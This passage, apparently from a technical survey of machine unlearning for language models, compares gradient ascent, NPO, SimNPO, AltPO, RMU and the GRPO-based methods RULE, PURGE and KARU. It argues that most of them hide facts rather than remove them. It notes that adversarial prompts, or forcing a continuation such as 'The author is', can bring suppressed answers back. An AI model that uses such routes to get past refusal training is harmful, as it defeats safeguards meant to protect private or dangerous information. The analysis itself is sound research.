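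The pipeline first rewrites each forget question in four ways: a plain rewording, a version set in some context, a noisy version, and one that changes the logic, such as asking for the parts of an email address. The writing model then writes a relevant but uninformative answer to each, and a checking step sends back any answer that might leak something private. The pipeline also cuts the answers into sentence-completion exercises, so that the new behaviour doesn't depend on the question format, and mixes in generic questions. Training uses the ordinary loss on all of this, plus two terms that protect the retain set.

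When Xu, Zhao and colleagues used ReLearn to make a model forget 20 TOFU authors, the model left the target knowledge out of its answers to 85% of questions about those authors. It kept 89% of the knowledge it was meant to retain, compared with 94% before unlearning. With NPO and a retain loss, the figures were 95% and 47%. GPT-4o rated the fluency of replies to questions about the forgotten authors at 4.76 out of 5 for ReLearn and 1.25 for NPO.

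In the 85% figure, a reply counts as forgetting if it mentions few of the key names and details or contradicts the true answer. A vague reply therefore passes even if the weights still hold the email address. ReLearn's loss, like that of refusal tuning, never refers to the true answer. ReLearn is a well-designed form of suppression, and it retains other knowledge better partly because it requires a smaller change.

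### Gradient ascent and the collapse it causes

Gradient ascent attacks the true answer directly. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, training minimises

gradient ascent loss = log p

Training raised log p on these examples, so the idea is that lowering it should move the model back towards one that never saw them.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log p has no minimum. Cutting the answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, although the model stopped giving the answer long before. The gradient also grows as the probability falls. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as the model learns the word. Gradient ascent reverses the direction but keeps the same factor, so the gradient starts small for a well-known fact, where p is close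 to 1, and approaches full strength as p approaches 0.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. A Llama-2 model trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss answered "narr narr narr narr" when asked to name the geology author born in Karachi. A model trained without the retain loss gave the same answer when asked who the first president of the United States was. The model trained with the retain loss correctly named George Washington, then trailed off into "narrated by narrative narrator".

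Stopping early helps only a little. When the task was to forget two authors, the model matched a retrained model best at the sixth gradient step, and the match then worsened sharply. With ten or twenty authors, the model never matched well enough to pass the statistical test. The best stopping point also varied between tasks without a clear pattern, so a developer can't choose it in advance.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds the retain loss. Training on the retained examples helps keep the model's output coherent, but the forget term still has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the loss by making the forgotten answers less likely. On the historical facts, GradDiff cut worst-case accuracy to 2%. The model's general replies were much worse than the original's, which Singh and colleagues attribute largely to the model repeating a single token.

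### From preference pairs to NPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of preference training, offers a loss with a floor. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₊ and q₋ those of the reference model. For each pair,

DPO loss = −(1/b) log σ( b log(p₊/q₊) − b log(p₋/q₋) )

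where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the reference model and as the rejected one loses it. The strength parameter b sets how quickly the loss levels off once the gap is wide.

When a preference loss is used for unlearning, the true answer becomes the rejected one, and the developer has to choose a preferred one. The obvious choice is "I don't know", but the model tends to start giving that reply to questions it should still answer. In experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, a model trained this way replied "I don't know that" to the question about the first president, even though the training included a retain loss.

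Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer. Deleting its term leaves −b log(p/q) inside σ, where p and q now refer to the answer to be forgotten. Since σ(−b log(p/q)) equals 1/(1 + (p/q)ᵇ), the loss becomes

NPO loss = (2/b) log( 1 + (p/q)ᵇ )

The factor in front only sets the scale. The 1 inside the logarithm is the important part. As p approaches zero, so does (p/q)ᵇ, and the loss levels off at zero. Without the 1, the loss would be 2 log(p/q), and minimising it would be gradient ascent again, apart from its scale and a constant.

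Differentiating the loss shows how the two methods are related:

NPO gradient = [ 2pᵇ / (pᵇ + qᵇ) ] × gradient ascent gradient

On each example, NPO pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but scales the push by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. At the start the model is identical to its reference copy, so p = q and the weight is 1. With b = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89 when the answer has become ten times less probable. It falls to 0.48 at p/q = 10⁻⁵ and to about 0.18 at p/q = 10⁻¹⁰, because (10⁻¹⁰)⁰·¹ = 0.1 and 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18. With a smaller b the weight falls more slowly, and as b approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

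A long answer can reach a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ without an extreme change in any one token, because its probability is a product over all its tokens. For a 20-token answer, each token's probability only has to fall to about a third of its former value. But if a one-token answer such as "Karachi" drops from 90% to 0.9%, the model has in practice stopped producing it, and the weight is still 0.77.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in a simple classification model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The experiments on TOFU were consistent with this. NPO with a retain loss was the only method that could make the model forget 20 authors, pass the comparison with a retrained model and remain useful. With carefully chosen loss weights, it could make the model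 forget 180 of the 200 authors. A model trained this way answered the question about the geology author in a normal sentence with an invented name, Adeel Ahmed Riaz.

Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as retention, which surprised the team. Forgetting got worse only when they raised the weight to 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it, which is roughly how a retrained model would behave.

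### What the brake leaves uncontrolled

NPO's weights prevent runaway training, but they take effect late. Fan and colleagues measured the weights during training and found most of them near 1 throughout the first pass over the data. In that phase NPO behaves much like gradient ascent, and the model's usefulness dropped early, before the weights had shrunk enough to do much. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) point out in *BLADE* that the gradient also keeps shrinking without reaching zero, so a long run still trains against answers that the model no longer gives.

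NPO also doesn't distinguish between a fact and the words around it. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, use the example "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". Only the place needs to be forgotten, but NPO makes the whole sentence less probable, including "was born in", which the model also has to produce in sentences about other people. In their tests on ten TOFU authors, NPO reduced the model's utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. They then had GPT-4 mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model got worse at predicting the harmless words even though training no longer targeted them. Adding an ordinary training loss on the harmless words slowed the decline considerably.

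Part of the reason is that the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. Training can make "Karachi" less probable by lowering its score or by raising the scores of thousands of other words, and the NPO loss is the same either way. Xu, Zhao and colleagues call a related problem the probability seesaw. When training makes "Hobbiton" less probable as the home of Bilbo Baggins, a near-copy such as "Hobbit" can become more probable. In one of their examples, an NPO-trained model gave an email address that differed from the real one by a single letter, which satisfies the loss but still reveals nearly the whole address.

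The brake also depends only on the probability of the listed answer. Once the model is unlikely to produce that answer, the brake weakens further updates, regardless of what knowledge the weights still hold. Gradient ascent keeps updating the model past that point, but it acts on the same output probability and ruins the model in the process.

### SimNPO and AltPO

SimNPO changes the measure that determines when NPO's updates weaken. Fan and colleagues argue that the original model is a poor baseline because it has memorised some facts much more strongly than others. NPO initially gives strongly and weakly memorised answers the same weight, then lowers each answer's probability relative to its starting value. As a result, it suppresses weakly memorised answers too much and may not suppress strongly memorised ones enough.

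Their loss removes the reference model and divides by the length of the answer:

SimNPO loss = −(2/b) log σ( −(b/n) log p )

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. (The full version has a further margin term, which they normally set to zero.) If m is the typical probability per token, meaning the geometric mean p¹ᐟⁿ, the weight on the gradient ascent step is

(1/n) × 2mᵇ / (1 + mᵇ)

The second factor now depends on the probability the model currently gives the answer. With b = 2, it is about 0.9 when the typical token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.02 when the typical token has a probability of 0.1. Answers that start with a low probability therefore get small updates from the first step. The factor 1/n also reduces the updates for long answers. Fan and colleagues found these easier to unlearn, with NPO matching a retrained model better on the longer half of the forget set than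 on the shorter half.

When used to forget ten TOFU authors, SimNPO came closer to the retrained model than NPO did (a p-value of 0.99 against 0.79, where higher means harder to tell apart). Both methods also made the model much worse at answering questions about the retained fictional authors, who are the most similar to the forgotten ones. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO. Overall utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO, because that score also averages in general world facts, where the overlap barely changed.

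AltPO (alternate preference optimization) returns to full DPO and puts a better answer in the preferred slot. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that NPO doesn't teach the model what to say after unlearning, which often leads to nonsense. AltPO generates plausible alternative answers to each question, trains the model to prefer them over the true answer, and adds the usual retain loss. For Ameen's birthplace, the preferred answers might name Lahore, Cairo or Lisbon. Using several alternatives matters because a model trained on only one would learn to state that falsehood with confidence.

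AltPO controls more of the outcome than any other method here that trains on answers, because it sets which answers become less likely, which become more likely, and how far the model may drift from the original.

### RMU, a comparison from outside alignment

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP questions, trains the model's internal state at one chosen layer rather than its answers. For text from the forget set, it pushes that state towards a random vector with the loss ‖h(x) − c·u‖², where h(x) is the state, u the random vector and c its scale. On the retain set, as *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) explains, training keeps the state close to the original model's. Later layers then receive noise whenever the forbidden topic comes up. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) points out that this also happens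 when a forgotten term appears in a document the user supplies, so the model has trouble using the information in that document.

### What the methods forget, and what goes with it

Singh and colleagues tested most of these methods under the same strict scoring, so their results can be compared directly. In the table, "target" is the percentage of forget questions that the model still answers correctly under at least one wording, so lower is better. "Related" is the average accuracy on neighbouring facts that the model should retain, so higher is better. The results for historical facts are from Llama-3.2-3B, and the famous people are the ten from RWKU.

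| Method | History: target | History: related | People: target | People: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 78.6 | 60.8 |
| Refusal tuning | – | – | 74.8 | 59.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| GradDiff | 2.0 | 46.8 | 22.1 | 40.4 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 50.4 | 38.0 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | – | – |

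When the targets were famous people, NPO lowered accuracy on them by 28 percentage points and on their neighbours by 23. DPO lowered both by about 36 points. Targets and neighbours were scored differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but neither method looks selective. A developer who checked only general ability would miss the drop on neighbours, because the NPO-trained model scored 62.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 63.4% for the original.

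Models retained related facts better in the history tests than in the tests on famous people. Singh and colleagues explain that for the famous people, the retain examples used in training had nothing in common with those used for evaluation. RMU left the related historical facts almost entirely intact, but it lowered the MMLU score by ten points and made general replies worse.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, giving each 27 rounds of tuning. It scored how much of the target knowledge was forgotten, how hard it was to detect that the model had ever trained on it (privacy), and how useful the model remained. Higher forgetting scores mean more was forgotten. A model retrained without the target data scores 0.31, since it can still guess. SimNPO came closest at 0.32 and ranked first overall. NPO scored 0.52, DPO with refusals 0.56, AltPO 0.63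 and GradDiff 0.97. These four forgot more than the retrained model, which made their earlier training on the data easy to detect, and their privacy scores were 0.06 or lower. Refusal tuning forgot less than the retrained model, scoring 0.08. Someone who only wants the model to stop stating a fact may well prefer AltPO, which kept its utility at 0.95.

Rankings of these methods are not stable, though. Dorna and colleagues got a very different order when they combined the same scores in another way. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran SimNPO on the same benchmark with a model of the same family and size, and the model barely forgot anything. It still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.84, compared with 0.12 for a retrained model.

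Published scores for NPO on the Harry Potter novels in MUSE differ widely. A model retrained without the novels scores about 69 on retained knowledge. For NPO with a retain loss, Zhou and colleagues report 10.6, *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports 23.7, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report 57.4. On questions about the novels, the model scored zero in the first two cases and exactly as well as the retrained model in the third. Tuning, and in some cases the choice of base model, can affect the results more than the choice of method.

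Damage to neighbouring facts appears far more consistently, and linear regression shows why. The model's prediction for an input x is θ·x, where θ is the weight vector. Gradient ascent on a single example to be forgotten, x_f, moves θ only along x_f, so the prediction for any other input x changes in proportion to x·x_f. Predictions change most for inputs that resemble x_f and don't change for inputs at right angles to it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that collateral forgetting is localised in this way in linear regression, and extends the analysis to training on random labels in logistic regression.

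The same pattern appears in language models, although they are far from linear. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal representation, and found that the closest ones lost the most. It proposes training more often on those examples. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that such closeness is also why the BBC news articles in MUSE are hard for every method. The articles to forget and those to keep come from the same outlet, and their vocabulary similarity is 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for the Harry Potter material.

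## How reinforcement learning suppresses a fact

Refusal tuning and the preference losses train on answers prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. A developer who wants a model to stop naming the author of *The Shining* only needs to write an automatic check for whether an answer contains the name, not replacement answers. The check tests only the text of the answer.

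### Quark and DeMem

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used rewards to make GPT-2 models "unlearn" toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition. In each round, the model continues a set of prompts, a scoring tool rates the continuations, and the algorithm sorts them by score into equal-sized groups (five in the toxicity experiments). The model then trains on all the continuations with the ordinary next-word loss and a penalty for drifting from the original model. During this training, each prompt carries a marker for its continuation's group. To get clean text afterwards, the user adds the best group's marker to the prompt.

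On harmless prompts, Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52% to 3.5%, and the text remained about as fluent as before. But the model also trains on the toxic continuations, labelled with the marker for the worst group, so it learns when to write toxic text as well as when to avoid it. Quark is therefore designed to suppress toxic text rather than remove the model's ability to write it. It also targeted qualities of style, which a scoring tool can recognise in any text, rather than facts.

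DeMem, which Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad published in 2023, came closer to targeting stored content. According to Zaradoukas and colleagues, it rewards a model for wording its output differently from memorised text while keeping the meaning. This could help prevent word-for-word copying, but a paraphrase of a private fact still reveals it.

### One step of GRPO

The more recent methods RULE, PURGE and KARU target facts, and all can use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm to train a mathematics model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the second network that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses to estimate the expected reward.

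Suppose the prompt is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and the forbidden name is Stephen King. The model samples eight answers. Six name King, one names another author and one is a refusal. The check gives a reward of 1 to each answer that avoids the name and 0 to the rest. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards of 1 and 0. Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the spread is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The two answers that avoid the name, the refusal and the wrong name, both get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73. The six others each get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

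The update then changes the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of the sampled answers:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. If A is positive, raising ρ increases the first term, so training makes the token more probable, and if A is negative, training makes it less probable. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%, or from lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. This keeps a single batch of answers from changing the model too much.

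The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when "The author is Stephen King" has a negative advantage, the update lowers the probability of "The author is" as well as the name.

### When every answer avoids the name

As training succeeds, more of the eight answers avoid the name, and the advantages change:

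| Answers that avoid the name | Their advantage | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers avoid the name, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The spread is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then no longer changes the weights, even if they still encode the name. A model that never learned who wrote the novel and a model that stores the name but always declines to answer would both get eight rewards of 1, so GRPO cannot push the second model towards the first.

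The training signal fades as the model names King less often, and eventually disappears. If the model avoids the name in 99% of its answers, about 92% of groups (0.99⁸) contain no slip and contribute nothing. In most of the others, a single answer names King and gets an advantage of −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the spread makes advantages larger when nearly all answers in a group agree. The division therefore keeps the penalty for rare slips large, but it has no effect on a slip that the model never samples. NPO, by contrast, continues to lower the probability of its listed answer, though weakly, even when the model would almost never produce it.

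In a group without slips, only the KL penalty can still change the weights, and it pulls the model back towards the reference model. If the reference is the original model, it pulls the model towards naming King.

The advantages are also zero if all eight answers name King, so training has nothing to reinforce. RULE therefore teaches the model to refuse before reinforcement learning starts.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

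What would the model look like if training worked perfectly? For a single prompt there is an exact answer. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, q(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Leaving aside the clipping and the division by the spread, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/q(y) )

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. The quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/q(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer. Calling it c and solving for π(y) gives π(y) = q(y) × exp((r(y) − c)/β). Since c is the same for all answers, it only makes the total come to 1, so

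π(y) is proportional to q(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities as in the reference model, however strong the training is.

Suppose the reference model names King with a probability of 0.90, gives wrong names with a total probability of 0.05, and refuses with a probability of 0.05. Let β be 0.2. A reward of 1 then multiplies a probability by e⁵ ≈ 148, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The results for two different rewards are:

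| Answer | Reference model | Reward for refusing | Reward for avoiding the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Wrong names | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.471 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.887 | 0.471 |

Rewarding refusals raises their rate from 5% to about 89%. But the correct answer is still 18 times as likely as all the wrong names combined, as it was before training. If someone stops the model from refusing, for example by making it continue from "The author is", it will say King about 95% of the time, provided the proportions between the names hold. A smaller β makes the correct answer less likely, with a probability of 0.08% at β = 0.1, but the ratio is still 18.

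A reward for avoiding the forbidden name, King, also favours wrong names, which together become about eight times as likely as King. If the model can't refuse, it says King only 11% of the time. If it can, it makes false statements in nearly half of its answers. This policy is still the reference distribution with King's probability reduced by a known factor. Dividing out that factor recovers the original answer, so the optimal policy hides the fact without requiring the model to lose it.

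The derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so teaching a model to refuse questions about King can make it refuse questions about other novelists. The formula doesn't account for this effect, or show how the model will respond to a differently worded question about King.

It also describes the end point of training, and real runs may stop well before that. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so the effective size of the reward varies between groups and the exact numbers would differ. The result about equal rewards is more robust, because answers with equal rewards in the same group always get equal advantages.

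PURGE also departs from the formula because it replaces its reference model with the current model at the start of every round. If each round reached its optimum, the exp(r(y)/β) factors would multiply, and after T rounds the policy would be proportional to q(y) × exp(T × r(y)/β), where q is the original model. The penalty then limits how far the model can move in one round, but not in total.

### RULE

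Zhang and colleagues treat unlearning as learning which questions to stop answering. Their method, RULE, begins with a warm start: ordinary refusal tuning on questions about the target. The refusals name the person, as in "I'm not certain about Stephen King", so that the model associates refusing with that person rather than with questions in general.

A model tuned this way also refuses similar questions that it should answer. RULE therefore adds boundary queries, which GPT-4o-mini writes by replacing the person in each forget question with another well-known figure, such as J.K. Rowling, and otherwise changing the sentence as little as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses both kinds of question.

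The reward depends on the type of question. On a question about the target, an answer gets 0.5 for matching a phrase on a list of refusals and 0.5 for mentioning the target's name, so "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" gets the full reward of 1. On a boundary question, an answer gets 0.5 for not refusing and 0.5 if its wording overlaps enough with the original model's answer.

On the forget questions, this reward scores true and false answers the same. "Stephen King was born in Portland" and "Stephen King was born in Boston" each earn 0.5 for mentioning the name. By the result about equal rewards, the reward does not push training to change which of the two is more likely. The reference model strengthens this effect. RULE uses the refusal-tuned model as its reference so that the KL penalty doesn't undo the refusals, and refusal tuning never trained against the true answer either.

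Zhang and colleagues tested RULE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on famous people from RWKU. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. The original model averaged 76.9 on the target and 87.6 on neighbouring facts. The warm start alone lowered the target score to 57.1, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then lowered it to 27.7, with neighbouring facts at 73.7. NPO left the target at 40.3 and neighbouring facts at 75.1. RULE used about 12% as much forget data as the other methods, and its reinforcement learning stage took 20 steps, or under half an hour on four GPUs.

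A refusal contains almost none of the correct wording, so it gets a low score whatever the model knows. On direct questions, the model scored 16.8 after GRPO, compared with 39.0 for plain NPO. On adversarial prompts, it scored 38.3, compared with 35.3 for NPO. RULE's lead was largest where the test questions most resembled the training questions, and it disappeared on prompts designed to get around a refusal.

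Removing the warm start left the target score at 71.4, close to the original, because the model produced too few refusals to reinforce. Replacing the boundary queries with questions about other targets made the model forget slightly more (a target score of 19.9), but its score on neighbouring facts fell sharply to 23.6. The refusals therefore stay narrow mainly because the boundary queries are closely matched questions about other people.

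Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem that RULE generalises better than supervised refusal tuning. It compares only upper limits on the two methods' errors, so the method with the smaller limit could still have the larger error. The comparison also assumes that refusal tuning uses no retain examples and has the worst possible rate of false refusals. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to refusal tuning with an added retain loss.

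### PURGE

PURGE, which Zaradoukas and colleagues published in January 2026, gives a reward of 1 to any answer that contains none of 50 forbidden entries and 0 to any other answer, so the model doesn't have to refuse. The entries are names, titles and places that characterise the target. An entry of several words counts as present only if the answer contains all of those words.

To build the list, PURGE prompts the model with RWKU's refusal-tuning questions and records its answers. GPT-4 extracts the entries most specific to the target person from those answers, and the team checks them and keeps the top 50. The list therefore reflects this particular model's output about the person. It uses 22 times fewer tokens than NPO's forget set and 46 times fewer than DPO's.

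The forgetting was modest. With Phi-3 Mini, the overlap with correct answers fell from 0.483 to 0.428 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, from 0.523 to 0.422 on direct questions, and from 0.601 to 0.481 on adversarial prompts. On direct questions, the overlap was still about four fifths of its original level. Zaradoukas and colleagues report 11% unlearning effectiveness, with 98% of the original utility kept. The 11% is close to the average drop, in percentage points, on direct questions and adversarial prompts.

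NPO made the model forget much more in the same experiments, with a score of 0.257 on direct questions, but it also lowered the score on direct questions about neighbours from 0.538 to 0.457. PURGE kept that score at 0.525. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute the gap in forgetting to NPO's larger forget set and expect PURGE to need more rounds of training to match NPO.

The results also depended on which model extracted the list, at least for Stephen King. The score on direct questions was 0.200 with a list from DeepSeek R1 and 0.338 with one from Gemini 3. This difference is larger than the average improvement from PURGE, although Zaradoukas and colleagues call the method's behaviour consistent across these models. The DeepSeek list also gave the lowest score on neighbouring facts, which suggests that it covered more.

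### What PURGE's guarantees cover

PURGE's three theorems all concern the model's outputs. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the knowledge may remain in the model's internal representations. The theorems also guarantee less about outputs than the paper's summary suggests.

The suppression theorem is about leakage, the probability p that an answer contains a forbidden entry. For GRPO, it has leakage shrinking by at least a fixed factor at every update:

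pₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηε) pₜ

Here η is the step size and ε the clipping threshold. If this held, leakage would fall geometrically towards zero. But the proof relies on the false claim that a zero reward and clipping together guarantee such a drop for every forbidden answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a certain point, but it doesn't force the probability to move at all. For example, if all eight answers in a group contain forbidden entries, every advantage is zero and the reward changes nothing. The geometric decline is therefore an assumption about training rather than a consequence of the algorithm.

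Leakage did not fall to zero in the experiments. To explain this, the paper offers a more general version of the theorem, in which every update mixes a small share α of the original model back into the policy. GRPO does no such mixing, but Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that the KL penalty and random noise have a similar effect. In the long run, this version guarantees only that

final leakage ≤ original model's leakage

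A model that had learned nothing from PURGE would satisfy this. The paper still counts the theorem as confirmed in practice if the average reward ends higher than it started.

The theorem also averages leakage over the training questions. The paper's conclusion mentions bounds showing that forgetting extends beyond those questions, but none of the three theorems contains such a bound.

The second theorem limits the damage to other abilities. If u is any score between 0 and 1,

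change in average u ≤ √( KL/2 )

where KL is the divergence between the final and the original model. This follows from a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, and it is correct when KL is measured on the questions that u scores. PURGE, however, trains and computes its penalty only on questions about the target. A small divergence there doesn't guarantee a small one on questions about history or arithmetic. The penalty also refers to the renewed reference model, so it places no fixed limit on the distance from the original.

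Zaradoukas and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.05, which gives a limit of √0.025 ≈ 0.158. They describe this as a relative drop of at most 16%, but the theorem limits the absolute change. The original model's reasoning score was 0.428, so a fall of 0.158 would be a loss of 37%. The limit could be looser still, because the method estimates divergence token by token, while a score usually depends on the whole answer. If 0.05 is an average per token, a 20-token answer has a total divergence of about 1, and the limit rises to 0.71. The actual losses were much smaller than any of these figures. General ability, for example, fell from 0.680 to 0.644. The benchmark results, rather than the theorem, are good evidence that PURGE does little harm to the model's other abilities.

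According to the third theorem, the average difference in loss between a model trained with PURGE and one retrained on only the retained data shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. The proof assumes that each update exactly solves a KL-penalised problem over probability distributions, like the one solved above for a single prompt. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training can't set each prompt's distribution freely. Similar average losses also wouldn't make the two models equivalent, since very different answers can have the same loss.

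Zaradoukas and colleagues say they can't test this theorem because they can't train a language model from scratch. Their results on TOFU come close to such a test, since TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison. A higher p-value means a model is harder to tell apart from the retrained one. PURGE reached 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, against 1.9 × 10⁻²² for the model before unlearning, while NPO reached 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and AltPO 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. All four models fail the test, but PURGE's was almost as easy to tell apart from the retrained model as the one before unlearning. Its utility was also practically unchanged, at 0.599, which is consistent with PURGE having barely altered the model.

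### KARU

RULE and PURGE give each answer a single reward, although only a few of its words may convey the fact. *What Should LLMs Forget*, from October 2026, found that such words made up less than 10% of the tokens in a model's answers on RWKU. Its method, KARU (knowledge association reinforcement unlearning), gives each token its own reward.

The paper calls its target a knowledge association, meaning the model's probabilities for the next token at the point where the fact is about to appear. For "Stephen King's first published novel is", that is the distribution from which the model would pick "Carrie". Ideally, this distribution would match that of a model retrained without the fact. The paper shows that moving towards such a match is the same as reinforcement learning with this reward for each token:

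ideal reward = −log( current probability / retrained model's probability )

The reward is negative for tokens to which the current model assigns too much probability and positive for those to which it assigns too little. If the model matched the target perfectly, the reward would be zero for every token, so training would stop there.

No retrained model is available for famous people, so KARU keeps only the sign. On a question about the target, tokens that express the fact get −1, tokens in refusal phrases get +1, and all others get 0. On a question to be retained, tokens that express the fact get +1 and tokens in refusal phrases get −1. An automatic name tagger picks out the tokens that express facts.

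This approximation removes the natural stopping point, because a token that expresses the fact gets −1 even if the retrained model would guess it just as often. The +1 for refusals has a weaker justification, since a retrained model would often guess rather than refuse. The paper treats refusal as the desired behaviour because earlier methods did.

KARU adds a second term that maximises the entropy of the next-token probabilities wherever the model states the fact. Entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. To support this choice, the paper compares 50 real facts with 50 invented ones. Entropy averaged 1.42 on the real facts and 3.96 on the invented ones, so a model spreads probability over more tokens when it doesn't know a fact. Because the term uses the whole distribution over next tokens, it can also make other likely tokens that reveal the fact less probable, which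 a reward for the sampled token alone can't do.

But the flattening term applies only where the model has written one of the listed fact tokens. Once the model refuses every training question, the term is zero and the −1 rewards disappear too. KARU uses more information than RULE while the model is still revealing the fact, but like RULE, it has nothing to train against once the model stops.

The last component is extra training on retained examples close to the forget set. The table gives the paper's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, where both reinforcement learning methods use GRPO. The scores again measure overlap with the correct answer, and the "target" column also includes fill-in-the-blank sentences.

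| Method | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Target, overall | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.3 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Refusal tuning | 47.1 | 51.6 | 58.7 | 77.9 |
| NPO | 22.9 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| RULE | 23.7 | 41.1 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| KARU | 11.2 | 34.0 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Models trained with KARU forgot clearly more than those trained with RULE, with nearly the same damage to neighbouring facts. Token rewards alone lowered the target score from RULE's 32.5 to 25.6. Flattening lowered it further, to 22.1, but also reduced the score on neighbouring facts to 65.3. Sampling close neighbours more often recovered most of that loss. KARU also outperformed RULE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a target score of 29.0 compared with 43.5.

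The table gives less support to the idea that reinforcement learning is inherently better than a preference loss. Zhang and colleagues had found RULE well ahead of NPO on the target, at 27.7 against 40.3 (lower is better). In this rerun, with the same model and benchmark, NPO did slightly better than RULE on both the target and the neighbouring facts. The results differ mostly because NPO's target score improved by almost nine points. KARU still beats NPO overall, but is a point behind on adversarial prompts.

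Results on the Harry Potter novels in MUSE vary in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that RULE almost eliminated correct answers about the novels without lowering the utility score, which was 55.2 before and 55.6 after. *What Should LLMs Forget* reports similar forgetting with RULE on a different 7-billion-parameter model, but utility fell from 71.0 to 55.6. With KARU, it fell to 60.0.

*What Should LLMs Forget* compared each unlearned model's output probabilities with the original model's on 300 questions about Stephen King. Under RULE, the divergence was 0.77 at tokens that express a fact and 0.25 at ordinary ones. Under KARU, it was 1.13 and 0.22, so the token rewards concentrated the change on facts, as intended. Within each fact, however, the change fell mostly on the first token. After "was born in", for example, the model was no longer likely to begin the right answer, but given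 that first token, its predictions for the rest were largely unchanged.

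## How the choice of reward decides what the model learns

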